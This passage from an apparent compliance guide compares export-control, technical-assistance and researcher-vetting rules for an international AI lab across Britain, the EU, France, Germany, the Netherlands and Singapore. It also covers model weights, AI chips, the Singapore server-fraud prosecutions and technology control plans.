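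Parties do not have to notify the government of asset deals, but ministers can start examining one up to five years after completion, usually within six months of learning about it. The lab can notify voluntarily to get an earlier answer, and the first stage of the review takes up to 30 working days. Investors must notify the government of some investments in companies working on AI, such as buying more than 25% of the shares. The government consulted in 2025 on changing which activities this requirement covers.

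### A Chinese researcher who works from Beijing for a month

A Chinese citizen who joins a London lab on a Skilled Worker visa to fine-tune its own closed model probably needs an ATAS certificate before she applies for the visa. Once she starts work, the lab can give her the weights and the training code without an export licence.

She then spends a month in Beijing and continues the project. The table compares an ordinary language model with one the lab has modified to write intrusion software, on the assumption that nothing suggests military or WMD use.

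| What she does | Does the model or code leave the UK? | Licence for an ordinary model? | Licence for the cyber model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model in London | No | No | No |
| Takes the weights to Beijing on a laptop | Yes | No | Probably |
| Downloads the weights in Beijing | Yes | No | Probably |
| Opens unpublished training code from Beijing | Yes | No | Yes, if the code itself is controlled |
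| Sends prompts to the model in London | No | No | Only if the answers contain controlled technology |

British law therefore probably allows her to do everything with the ordinary model that she did in London. The answer would be different if she planned to work with a military institute in Beijing, or if the government had told the lab that the weights might go to such an institute. The lab should ask her before she leaves whether she will work with anyone else there. It should also check whether the model or its code includes American material, because US law could then also apply to the trip.

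The safest arrangement is for her to start and monitor training runs on the London servers without downloading the weights. If the data she sends contains nothing controlled, the new weights stay in London. If she fine-tunes a copy on a computer in Beijing instead, she may need to check Chinese export rules before sending the result back.

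## The European Union: technical assistance, national lists and restricted laboratories

A lab in Paris, Berlin or Amsterdam, like one in London, can usually show controlled technology to a colleague of any nationality without an export licence. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets the main rules for all 27 member states. It covers exports of dual-use items, technical help to people from outside the Union, and a few movements between member states. National officials grant the licences, and each state can add its own controls. Some states also vet researchers before they enter a sensitive laboratory, and this vetting may matter more than the export rules for a lab with staff of many nationalities.

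### What counts as leaving the Union

Under the Regulation, a lab exports software or technology when it sends it electronically outside the EU's customs territory or makes it available electronically to people outside that territory. Giving a colleague in Singapore a login to a folder of controlled files in Paris may therefore be an export before she opens any of them. Under US rules, by contrast, having access to technology does not alone count as receiving it.

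Describing controlled technology on a phone call is also an export. Discussing it in person in Paris is not an export but can count as technical assistance. A researcher who carries controlled files out of the EU in her luggage can herself be the exporter.

The Regulation does not mention AI models. Someone in Singapore who sends prompts to a model in Paris receives answers, not a copy of the model, but "making available" software could be read to include letting people run it. This makes no difference for an ordinary model, which is on no control list. It would matter for a model that a lab had modified to write intrusion software, because the EU list covers such a model in much the same way as the British list does.

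Items in Annex I, the Union's control list, need a licence for every destination outside the EU. A standing permission called EU001 covers exports of most of these items to a group of close partners that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not Singapore. Another standing permission, EU007, lets companies send software and technology to their own subsidiaries in Singapore and some other countries, but only for commercial product development, so a non-profit research lab may not qualify. A global licence, which can cover several recipients for up to two years, might suit such a lab better, though it normally requires a written internal compliance programme.

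Unlisted items, such as ordinary closed weights, need a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that they may be intended for one of three uses:

- WMD, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported illegally from a member state.

An exporter who already knows of such a use has to notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

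It is doubtful whether China is under an arms embargo for this purpose. The Regulation counts only embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution. The EU's embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration by heads of government. National authorities may take a different view, so a lab should ask its national authority before sending weights to a Chinese military institute. The first and third uses apply to China in any case.

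### Sharing between two EU sites

Most listed items can move within the Union without an export licence, because requiring one between member states would undermine the common market. A Paris lab can email controlled process notes to its Amsterdam office, and a Chinese colleague there can read them. US rules on American technology still apply to any American material in the notes.

The exceptions are in Annex IV, a shorter list of especially sensitive items, such as some missile, nuclear and code-breaking technology. These need a licence even when they move between member states. An AI lab will seldom have any.

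A member state may also control a transfer to another member state if the item is only passing through. It can do so when three conditions are met:

1. The sender or the authorities know that the final destination is outside the EU.
2. Sending the item there directly would need a licence, and no general or global licence covers it.
3. Nobody will process the item in the second member state.

If a Berlin lab sends listed chip technology to its Paris office, which will forward it unchanged to Singapore, the lab may need a German licence for the first transfer, because Germany uses its power to license such transfers. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), which collects the national measures reported by member states, shows that the Netherlands also uses this power and France does not. The power helps Germany control where the files end up, but not what Paris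 staff learn from them.

Contracts, invoices and dispatch notes for listed items moving within the Union must state that the items are subject to controls if they leave it. An agreement between two sites of the same lab should include this statement.

### When helping a visitor needs a licence

The control on technical assistance in Article 8 is the closest thing in EU law to the US control on deemed exports. The European Union defines this assistance as any technical support, including instruction, advice, training and passing on "working knowledge or skills", even if it is entirely spoken.

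The first step is to decide whether the person helping is a "provider of technical assistance". There are three ways to become one:

- giving help from the EU into another country, for instance by video call from Paris to Shanghai;
- giving help inside another country while being a resident of a member state, for instance on a business trip;
- giving help inside the EU to a resident of a non-EU country who is there temporarily.

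The last of these can apply when nothing and nobody crosses a border during the conversation. It depends on where the visitor lives, not their nationality, as these examples in Paris show.

| Person receiving help | Covered by Article 8? |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen who has settled in Paris and works for the lab | No, because she lives in the EU |
| Chinese professor who lives in Shanghai and visits for six weeks | Yes |
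| French citizen who lives in Singapore and visits for six weeks | Yes |
| Chinese citizen who lives in Tokyo and visits for six weeks | No, because help to residents of Japan is exempt |
| Doctoral student from Chengdu who comes for two years | Unclear |

The doctoral student's case is difficult because the Regulation doesn't define "resident" or "temporarily". Someone who rents a flat and works in Paris for two years lives there in the ordinary sense, but she may intend to leave on a known date. A lab that shares anything sensitive with her should treat her as a visitor until the national authority says otherwise.

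The second step is to ask what the help relates to. Article 8 covers help related to items in Annex I. Teaching a visitor to make a listed kind of chip meets this condition, but teaching her to fine-tune an ordinary language model does not.

The third step is the purpose. Help needs a licence only if the authorities have told the provider that the items may be intended for one of the three uses that also trigger controls on unlisted exports. A provider who already knows of such a use has to notify the authorities, and should not give the help until they have decided. "Military end use" covers only putting an item into military equipment, using production or test equipment to develop, make or maintain military items, and using unfinished products in a plant that makes such items. General research for an army would not obviously fit.

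Article 8 exempts help to residents of the close partner countries, passing on public information and basic scientific research, some work by governments and armed forces, and the minimum help needed to install, run, maintain or repair an item that already has an export licence. If a Paris lab exports a licensed quantum computer to Singapore, its engineers don't need a second licence to explain how to operate it, but they do need one to explain how to build another if they know the buyer wants it for weapons work.

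The resemblance to the US rule is real, since both can restrict a conversation between two people in the same room. The differences mostly favour the European lab:

| | US deemed export | Help to a visitor under Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Most foreign citizens without permanent residence | Residents of non-EU countries who are in the EU temporarily |
| What they receive | Controlled technology or source code | Technical help related to a listed item |
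| Does the purpose matter? | Usually not | Yes, a sensitive end use is required |
| What triggers the duty | A licence requirement for the person's country | A warning from officials, or the provider's own knowledge |

In San Francisco, the lab may need a licence to let a visiting professor from Shanghai read listed process notes for a civilian phone chip, whatever she plans to do with them. In Paris, it doesn't need one if it keeps the notes in the EU and has no knowledge or warning of a weapons use. If it emails her the notes after she has gone home, that is an ordinary export to China and needs a licence even for a civilian purpose.

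A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, but Article 8 can also cover practical training that reveals neither. In practice, this broader scope will rarely outweigh the article's limit to sensitive end uses.

### Sanctions on Russia and Iran

EU sanctions apply separately and can be much stricter. The sanctions against Russia ban technical assistance on dual-use technology to people in Russia or for use there, even if no one intends to use it for weapons. A Russian engineer who lives in Berlin can still work on such technology, but the lab cannot let her use it for a former employer in Moscow. In October 2025 the EU also restricted certain AI and high-performance computing services for the Russian government and Russian organisations. Access to a hosted model may therefore be subject to EU controls even if no copy leaves the server.

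The EU reimposed its sanctions on Iran in September 2025. These also depend mainly on whether a person is in Iran or lives there, so an Iranian citizen settled in Amsterdam is treated differently from a collaborator in Tehran. A lab should switch off a staff member's access to controlled files during a family visit to Iran.

### Chips and model weights on the November 2026 list

The EU has changed Annex I twice in just over a year. The latest version, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the export software company AEB.

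The first change, in November 2025, introduced the "500 series", a set of entries for emerging technologies. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment among them. Until then, the EU list had followed what governments agreed in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia and decides by consensus. The law firm CM Trade Law's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025) gives 3A501.a.16 as a new entry for integrated circuits. Summaries of the change, including ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, give field-programmable logic devices as the example. Customers can reconfigure these chips with software after buying them, and AI labs seldom train models on them.

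The 2026 change adds advanced computing chips and assemblies, including chips with one or more digital processing units, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). That description fits GPUs. Britain's entry for AI chips has the same number, 3A501.a.16, as the EU's entry for integrated circuits, but the threshold and wording may differ, so a lab should check its chip's figures against the new Annex I. Until then, it should assume that sending an H200 server from Paris to Singapore requires an EU licence, in addition to any US permission for the chips.

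This does not restrict who may use the server in Paris. Nor does it stop the lab from moving it to Berlin.

For semiconductor technology, AEB lists additions under 3B501 for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks, and for cleaning single wafers. A lab that trains models will not own the machines for this work, but one that designs chips may receive a manufacturer's notes about them. The 2026 change also added certain libraries to the information security part of the list. Engineers who maintain a lab's cryptographic code should check whether their library is listed.

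Model weights appear in neither the published summaries of the two changes nor the national entries that the Official Journal of the European Union printed in May 2026. Ordinary closed weights of European origin can therefore go from Paris to Singapore or Beijing without an EU licence unless an end-use control or a sanction applies. A model specially designed for covert surveillance of people is a riskier case, because the Regulation separately controls unlisted surveillance items that officials believe may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

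### How national lists make the rules differ

Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Under Article 10, if one state has put an item on its published national list, the authorities in another state can also require a licence for it, but they first have to tell the exporter that the item may be intended for a use of concern.

Finland's list, for example, went further than the Union's on AI chips. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, notes that it covered GPUs, TPUs (Google's own AI chips), and related computers and technology. In July 2026 a Finnish lab therefore needed a licence to export GPUs that met the description. A French lab with the same GPUs needed one under the Finnish list only if French officials had contacted it. The November update to Annex I has probably removed much of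 this difference.

Lester lists Spain and the Netherlands as the other contributors to the compilation. Spain's list includes quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch list focuses on the machines that make advanced chips. Germany and France also have national controls. The German entries include technology for gate-all-around chips, including the "process recipes" that set the conditions for each manufacturing step. These entries apply to exports outside the EU and its close partners, so a Berlin engineer would not need a licence under them to send the recipes to London, but would need one to send them to Singapore. She would still have to check Annex I. Finland told the Commission that the 2025 version of Annex I had superseded most of Finland's own list, and the German entries may overlap with Annex I in the same way.

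The other national differences concern how much an exporter has to know. The table uses the measures in the information note of May 2026 and adds Sweden as an example of a stricter state.

| Measure | France | Germany | Netherlands | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion alone can trigger a licence requirement for unlisted exports | No | No | No | Yes |
| Help related to unlisted items can need a licence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
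| Suspicion alone can trigger duties for technical help | No | No | No | Yes |
| National controls on unlisted items | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controls on some transfers to other member states | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* warns that national measures risk creating a patchwork within the single market. The warning is fair for a chip company, but the patchwork will affect an AI lab that works mainly on unlisted models much less. The 2025 and 2026 updates have also moved some of the national controls into the common list.

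States also differ in the national general licences, or standing permissions, they offer. Germany has thirteen, including one for certain electronic transfers and one for certain software. France has eight, but they cover things like chemicals, graphite and aircraft repairs. The Netherlands has one, for information security items, which excludes destinations including China and India but not Singapore. A lab that expects to send listed code abroad every week should compare the licences' terms before choosing a site.

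### France: vetting at the laboratory door

France protects sensitive research by controlling entry to the places where it happens. A *zone à régime restrictif* (ZRR), or restricted-access zone, can be a whole laboratory or only some of its rooms. The government created the present system in 2011 and 2012 and reformed it in 2024. The protected fields include information and communication technology, so they can cover an AI lab's work.

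Anyone who wants to work, study for a doctorate, do an internship or provide services in a zone needs permission from the head of the organisation, who can grant it only after a favourable opinion from the responsible ministry. This applies to French citizens as well as foreigners, although the ministry can take a candidate's links with other countries into account. The head can normally authorise a short visit without the ministry's opinion.

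The process for a new researcher is roughly as follows:

1. The lab sends the ministry the candidate's identity documents, CV, funding and proposed research.
2. Security officials at the ministry assess the risk, which can take about two months.
3. If the opinion is favourable, the head of the lab may grant access for the stated work.
4. If it is unfavourable, the lab cannot let the person into the zone, however much it wants to hire them.

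The officials consider four risks: harm to France's economic competitiveness, the strengthening of foreign arsenals, the spread of WMD, and terrorism. The first risk makes the system much broader than export control. A ministry could refuse a researcher because she might take valuable but unlisted methods to a foreign competitor, even though the lab could lawfully email the same methods to her in Singapore.

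Unauthorised entry is a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison and a fine of €7,500. The lab also has to protect the zone's computer systems, because otherwise anybody with a password could read the files from home.

The zones let an international lab restrict access to only its most sensitive work and keep most of the building open to everyone. The main drawback is uncertainty in hiring, because a researcher may have turned down other jobs by the time the ministry replies. Job offers for a zone should therefore be conditional on access, and the lab should decide in advance whether a refused candidate could do useful work outside it.

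Public laboratories use the system most. A private company generally joins by agreement with the ministry, so an AI lab does not automatically become a restricted zone by setting up in France. If the French government helps to fund the lab or hosts it under a treaty, it may insist that the lab become one. The parties should agree who has the final say on access, since a lab with twenty member states may not want one of them to be able to veto its staff.

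### Germany: help to foreigners inside the country

Germany has no general system like the French one for vetting everyone who enters a sensitive laboratory. Its main rule, section 51 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, covers technical help that a German resident gives to a foreigner inside Germany. The rule is older than the EU Regulation and, like Article 8, applies according to what the help is for. It covers help for WMD and missiles, and for military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

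The difference is in who counts as a foreigner. Under German foreign trade law, this normally depends on where people live, so a Chinese citizen settled in Berlin would count as a resident. But section 51 also treats people as foreigners if their residence in Germany is limited to five years or less. The doctoral student from Chengdu whose status was unclear in Paris would be covered in Berlin if she had a three-year permit, but her German-born colleague and a Chinese researcher with permanent residence would not.

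The lab needs a licence only if the export control agency, BAFA, has told it about a prohibited use. If the lab itself knows of a prohibited use, it has to tell BAFA and wait for a decision. Public information and basic research are exempt. A three-year permit does not prevent a Chinese engineer from working on ordinary language models or reading listed chip technology for a civilian project.

A Berlin lab whose work could contribute to weapons should still record when each residence permit ends. It should also have someone researchers can approach as soon as a colleague's questions begin to suggest work on a missile guidance system, because a report that reaches BAFA three months later is of little use.

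Some vetting happens earlier, since German embassies can consult the security services about visa applicants from certain countries. Universities also set their own policies. In June 2023, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg stopped accepting researchers whose only funding was a scholarship from the China Scholarship Council, a Chinese state body. A lab that shares staff or buildings with a German university may have to follow its partner's rules as well as the law.

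Deutscher Bundestag's *Außenwirtschaftsverordnung wurde angepasst* (2026) reports that the government has amended the ordinance again, mainly on points of European law, and submitted this twenty-third set of amendments to parliament in October 2026. A lab should check section 51 in the amended text before relying on the five-year limit.

### The Netherlands: a plan to screen researchers

The Netherlands controls technical assistance more broadly than France or Germany does in one respect, because its controls can cover assistance related to unlisted items. The Strategic Services Act prohibits technical assistance for use in connection with WMD or the missiles that deliver them. As in Britain, the wording includes detecting and identifying such weapons, so it can also cover defensive work.

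The larger change would be a Dutch law to vet people before they gain access to sensitive technology at universities and research institutes. The education ministry consulted the public on a bill in 2025 and expected about 8,000 screenings a year. The bill would cover master's students as well as researchers, and a justice ministry agency would do the screening.

That number is an estimate of the workload, not of how many people would fail. It is still large for a small country, and any delay would fall in the months when universities recruit. The bill was still a proposal at that stage. Before promising anyone a starting date, a lab should confirm the bill's status with the government's contact point for knowledge security, which has advised Dutch institutions on foreign partnerships since 2022.

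The final law's definition of a research institute also matters. The proposal was aimed at knowledge institutions such as universities, so it might cover a non-profit lab but not a private AI company doing the same work. The rule could still affect a private lab indirectly if its doctoral students were registered at a Dutch university.

After the UN imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, the Dutch government barred Iranian citizens from certain nuclear sites and master's courses unless they obtained an exemption. In December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the state had not justified singling out everyone with Iranian nationality. A lab that responds to security concerns by refusing all Chinese or Iranian applicants would face a similar objection, and would have a weaker defence than a government carrying out a UN resolution. It is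 safer to decide which projects are sensitive and then assess each candidate's funding, employers and obligations abroad.

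## Singapore: strategic goods law and electronic transfers of technology

A lab can show controlled technology to staff of any nationality in its Singapore office without a Singaporean permit. The main law, the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*, covers goods and technology that leave the country. Unlike British and EU law, it has no rule on technical help given within the country, even for weapons of mass destruction. Helping someone build such weapons can still be a crime under other laws, such as the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act. Singapore also enforces UN sanctions, which can restrict work with people linked to Iran or North Korea.

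American technology remains subject to the EAR in Singapore, so a lab may still need US permission to share it with staff from third countries.

### When technology becomes accessible abroad

Under the Act, a person transmits technology by sending it electronically in Singapore, or by making it available on a computer there, so that someone in a foreign country can access it. This counts as transmission even if nobody opens the file. Password-protected technology also counts, because the definition includes access "on a request, or subject to a precondition".

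In these examples, the files contain technology on Singapore's control list.

| What a researcher does | Permit needed? |
|---|---|
| Explains the files to a Chinese colleague in the Singapore office | No |
| Emails them to that colleague, who is also in Singapore | No, unless someone abroad can open them too |
| Gives a colleague in London a login to the folder | Yes |
| Puts the files on a server so that she can read them herself in Tokyo | Yes |
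| Carries the files to Tokyo on a laptop | Yes |
| Describes the technology from memory at a meeting in Tokyo | No |

The last case falls outside the Act, which covers electronic transmission from Singapore and the export of documents, including digital ones, but not what a traveller remembers. The Act makes no exception for speech on a call, so a lab should treat reading the files aloud on a video call to London as a transmission.

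Cloud storage is riskier in Singapore than in Britain, where the intended recipient's location determines whether a transfer counts as an export. If a cloud company's engineers in Ireland can open a Singapore lab's files, the Act may treat the lab as having transmitted the files there. A person has a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the technology would become accessible abroad. A lab is safer if it encrypts the files before uploading them and keeps the keys in Singapore.

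The Act defines technology to include software, so the American debate about how to classify model weights hardly matters in Singapore. As in the EU, it is less clear whether letting people abroad use a hosted model makes it "available" to them, but this matters only if the model needs a permit.

Technology in the public domain is exempt, even from the control on weapons of mass destruction. The research exemption covers only transfers needed for research whose results "have no practical application", whereas the American exclusion depends mainly on whether researchers intend to publish. A safety lab usually wants its results to be useful, so it should not rely on this exemption. The Act also does not exempt unpublished papers sent to a foreign journal.

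### The end-use control

Unlisted goods and technology need a permit if the sender knows, has been officially warned or has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them.

Suppose a foreign biology institute asks a lab for a copy of its closed weights, and the institute's staff also ask how to spread a toxin as an aerosol. The lab should stop and find out why. It has a defence under the Act if it makes all reasonable inquiries and is satisfied with the answers, so it should keep a record of what it asked.

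Singapore's controls also cover work on detecting these weapons, as British and Dutch controls do, so a lab may need a permit to send a foreign partner unpublished methods for recognising nerve agents.

This part of the Act does not cover conventional military use. If a Chinese air force institute wanted ordinary Singaporean model weights to plan deliveries, Singapore's end-use control would not apply. The British military end-use control might apply to the same transfer from London. US rules could still apply if the weights were American or American staff helped.

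### Which AI items are on the list

The current list, the Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025, took effect on 1 December 2025. Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) says the list is based on the 2024 EU dual-use list and the 2024 munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The 2024 EU list predates the "500 series" that the EU added in November 2025 and the EU's November 2026 entry for AI chips. It has no entry based on TPP, so Singapore's list probably doesn't cover a GPU on its own.

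A complete server may be listed, however. Entry 4A003 on the 2024 EU list covers computers with an "adjusted peak performance" above 70 weighted teraflops. The measure counts trillions of operations per second on 64-bit numbers and multiplies the total by 0.3 for most processors, or by 0.9 for certain vector processors. An H200 performs about 34 trillion such operations per second without its specialised matrix units. Even with the lower weight, a server with eight of them exceeds the limit:

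34 × 0.3 × 8 ≈ 82

A lab should therefore assume that it needs a Singaporean permit, as well as any US permission, to send such a server to Malaysia or London. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and some newer AI chips do much less 64-bit arithmetic, so a more powerful AI server can fall below the limit.

Singapore's control list has no entry for ordinary model weights. It might cover a model that a lab has modified to write intrusion software, because it includes the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on such software, as do the British and EU lists. Its encryption entries may cover some servers and networking equipment.

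The list could soon change if Singapore copies the 500 series. Customs warns that a new order can make its past classification advice out of date, so a lab should ask again about borderline items.

### Permits a research lab would hold

A lab that trains ordinary language models may never need a permit to share its own work. One with a hardware or cybersecurity team might need some of these:

- **An individual permit** for a single transfer. Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Regulations* describe it as covering a one-time export or transmission of the items named in the permit. Customs has one form for electronic transfers and for carrying technology abroad by hand.
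- **A bulk permit** under the Strategic Trade Scheme, for repeated transfers. This would suit a team that shares listed files with its Paris office every week. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* advises businesses to set up an internal compliance programme.
- **An export permit** for listed equipment, such as a server that the lab is moving to another country. The lab should apply at least five working days before loading.

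The Act also covers brokering, or arranging deals that move controlled items between two foreign countries. A manager in Singapore who negotiates a transfer of sensitive technology from Paris to Shanghai may need a permit even though the files never pass through Singapore. The permit requirement applies only to technology that the government has specified for brokering or that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction.

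A first conviction for transferring items without a permit carries up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum fine is S$100,000 or three times the value of the items, whichever is greater. For closed weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, a fine based on value could far exceed S$100,000.

### Breaking US rules and breaking Singapore's

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A company that sends an American chip from Singapore to China without the US licence that BIS requires does not commit a Singaporean offence for that reason alone. It may commit an offence if the chip is on Singapore's own control list, or if the company lied to get the chip.

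The government restated this position in April 2025, when Singapore Customs and the trade ministry issued the advisory *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies*. The government does not condone businesses using their association with Singapore to get around foreign controls, and it promises to act against fraud. The advisory encourages businesses to check their customers and end users, and to look out for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes.

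In October 2025 Customs told traders to give fuller details in permit applications, including the brand, model, supplier and final use of the goods (*Full Declaration of Product Information in Permit Applications*, Singapore Customs, 2025). These details help officials see what is moving through the port, but only if traders report them truthfully.

### The server prosecutions

The main criminal cases concern the Aperia Group, a set of Singaporean technology companies. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, its executives falsely told the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went through Singapore to Malaysia.

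| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prosecutors charge three men with fraud |
| April 2026 | They charge Aperia's chief financial officer |
| July 2026 | They charge four companies and add fraud and money laundering charges against individuals; police block the sale of a S$55 million house and seize about S$1 million |
| November 2026 | They bring 41 charges against a fifth person |

The fifth defendant was a senior figure at two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe they were the proceeds of fraud, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). A lab that buys servers from a dealer in Singapore should therefore ask where they came from and what the dealer told the original supplier.

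By mid-November the cases involved five people and six companies, and no verdict had become public. The cases show that Singapore will bring fraud charges when foreign export controls are at stake.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Singapore's police and customs officers have also been investigating Megaspeed, the company at the centre of American suspicions about chip diversion, since February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), they are examining whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia then went elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore.

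BIS officials checked Megaspeed's site in June 2025. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed an offence relating to the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information to investigators, and Singapore barred her from returning. The police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

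The ministry says that Supermicro cooperated only to a limited extent and that American officials gave little help despite repeated requests. This is one government's account of a dispute, but it is plausible that the ministry had difficulty getting evidence, since most of the evidence about where the servers ended up is outside Singapore. By 17 November the two governments had agreed to keep communicating about the investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

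### Talks about the November 2026 rule

Singapore's government has tried to reassure the United States rather than challenge the new licence requirement in public. On 17 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use advanced chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

Wong expected Singapore to manage the effect on chips that companies buy through it but send elsewhere. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use, which are a small part of the trade. In 2025 a minister told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's accounts attributed a much larger share to Singapore because they recorded sales billed there. The small number of chips delivered to Singapore should make it easier for officials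 to check where they are.

The digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, on 17 November. They agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" for Singapore users to keep trusted access to American technology. Neither side announced an exemption, a quota or a faster licensing process. A lab should therefore plan on needing a licence until BIS publishes something more definite.

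Debets (2026), in *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, argues that companies improving their compliance now will have a head start in becoming trusted traders. This is reasonable, because good records should help with a licence application. But BIS's summary of the rule includes no exclusion for trusted traders in Singapore.

Teo has pointed to American AI companies' continued investment in Singapore. OpenAI started an applied AI lab there in May 2026, and Anthropic opened an office in October and agreed to hold technical exchanges with the country's AI safety institutions (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Having these companies nearby is useful for a safety lab, but their presence is weak evidence that a locally founded lab could get chips, because only American companies can use the rule's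 exclusion.

### Choosing Singapore for a lab with many nationalities

Singapore's export control law requires less staff screening than the laws of the other three jurisdictions. It has no deemed export rule and no equivalent of Britain's ATAS or France's restricted zones. A Chinese chip engineer with a work pass can start working on locally developed technology on her first day. Getting the work pass can depend partly on nationality, because Singapore's points system for professionals favours applicants whose nationality is less common among the employer's professional staff. That could make it harder to hire a large team from one country.

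Despite this freedom, the lab depends on US permission for hardware, including chips that it designs itself. BIS requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless they can show otherwise. Its November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Singapore (BIS). A hardware team there may therefore find it harder to have even a modest experimental chip made in Taiwan.

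A lab with Chinese links will also face more questions in Singapore than it would expect from the local statute, particularly about who owns it, who pays for its servers and who uses them. If a lab dishonestly tells a supplier that it alone will use a cluster, when it already plans to give a Chinese institute a share, it could face the kind of fraud charge that prosecutors brought in the Aperia case. If it decides to share the cluster only after delivery, it should tell the supplier and check whether it needs a US licence before giving the institute access.

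The lab should also be ready for an inspection. It can keep a register of each server's serial number, location and permitted users, and decide in advance how to show inspectors the machines without revealing confidential research. Singaporean officials can require information about transfers under the Act, and refusing without reasonable cause is an offence. Officials must normally keep the information confidential, but may pass it to a foreign government investigating an offence involving strategic goods if that government agrees to limits on how the information is used.

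## Setting access for each researcher: a worked comparison of four sites

A technology control plan sets out who may access which rooms, folders and servers, based on how export law treats each item and person. BIS asks for one with every application for a deemed export licence. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the plan must describe how the employer will keep the licensed technology from foreign staff whom no licence or exception covers. A lab that needs no licences can usually do without a plan, but every manager must then remember which colleague may see what.

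American universities publish their templates for technology control plans. *Technology Control Plans Best Practices* lists six minimum elements: institutional commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and self-evaluation with audits. The University of Arizona's *Technology Control Plan* (2025) adds rules on purchasing, shipping and reporting, and a page for each participant to sign.

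University plans mostly cover one research project at a time. An AI lab has a few large systems that nearly everyone uses, so starting with the items makes more sense than starting with the projects.

### The inventory and access levels

An inventory for a lab that trains models might begin like this:

| Item | Class | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and open weights | Outside the EAR | Anyone |
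| Closed American model, used through an API | No export, under BIS's advisory opinions | All staff |
| Closed American weights | EAR99, treated as technology | Named staff with no other employer, or whose other employers the lab has checked |
| The lab's unpublished training code | EAR99 in San Francisco; depends on origin elsewhere | Staff with no other employer, or whose other employers the lab has checked |
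| A chipmaker's notes on gate-all-around chips | ECCN 3E905 | Named staff, each with a recorded licence, exemption or finding that none is needed |
| GPU cluster | Listed hardware | Trained staff, with a quota for anyone who has another employer |

Each line should also give the item's origin, when it was classified and who classified it. A fine-tuned copy of a model needs its own line, because it may combine material from two countries or have abilities the original lacked.

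The University of Michigan's *Guidance for the TCP Security Checklist* puts all export-controlled information in a single sensitivity class, "High", with matching security requirements. A single class is easy to administer, but in an AI lab it would put ordinary training code under the same restrictions as a chipmaker's secrets, and engineers who use the code every hour would soon find ways around those restrictions. Several levels are harder to set up but easier to work with day to day.

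Within a level, a sensible default is to limit each release to the minimum the employee needs for the job, as required by an older set of licence conditions in BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals*.

### What to record about each person

The plan should list each person's site, current employers and source of pay. For people whose work involves controlled technology, it may also have to list their citizenships and permanent residencies, with dates. It should record when any status expires. A deemed export licence is valid only while the employee has a valid visa and work authorisation, so access should close automatically when either runs out.

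Each licence application can name only one foreign person, and BIS returns applications that list several. Five engineers who need licences therefore need five applications, and a licence for one doesn't let her brief the other four. Every year the employer must report any change in a licensed employee's job or immigration status. BIS says employers often report "no change" when the employee's documents have expired. The reporting duty ends when the employee gets a green card or leaves.

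The access system can store the result of each check, such as "may open the chip notes until 30 June", while a small compliance team keeps the passports and the reasoning, which managers don't need to see. This separation matters particularly in London, because British equality law treats nationality as part of race, and a duty under American law is not in itself a defence to a discrimination claim. A lab there should take legal advice before it excludes anyone from a project because of their nationality.

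### Rooms, networks and logs

Researchers can release technology as easily by talking as by sharing a file. Michigan State University asks its researchers to explain how they will keep discussions of controlled information in secure areas, and how they will mark, store, and return or destroy the material. The University of Pittsburgh suggests locked laboratories or "time blocking", which means doing controlled work only when nobody unauthorised can observe it.

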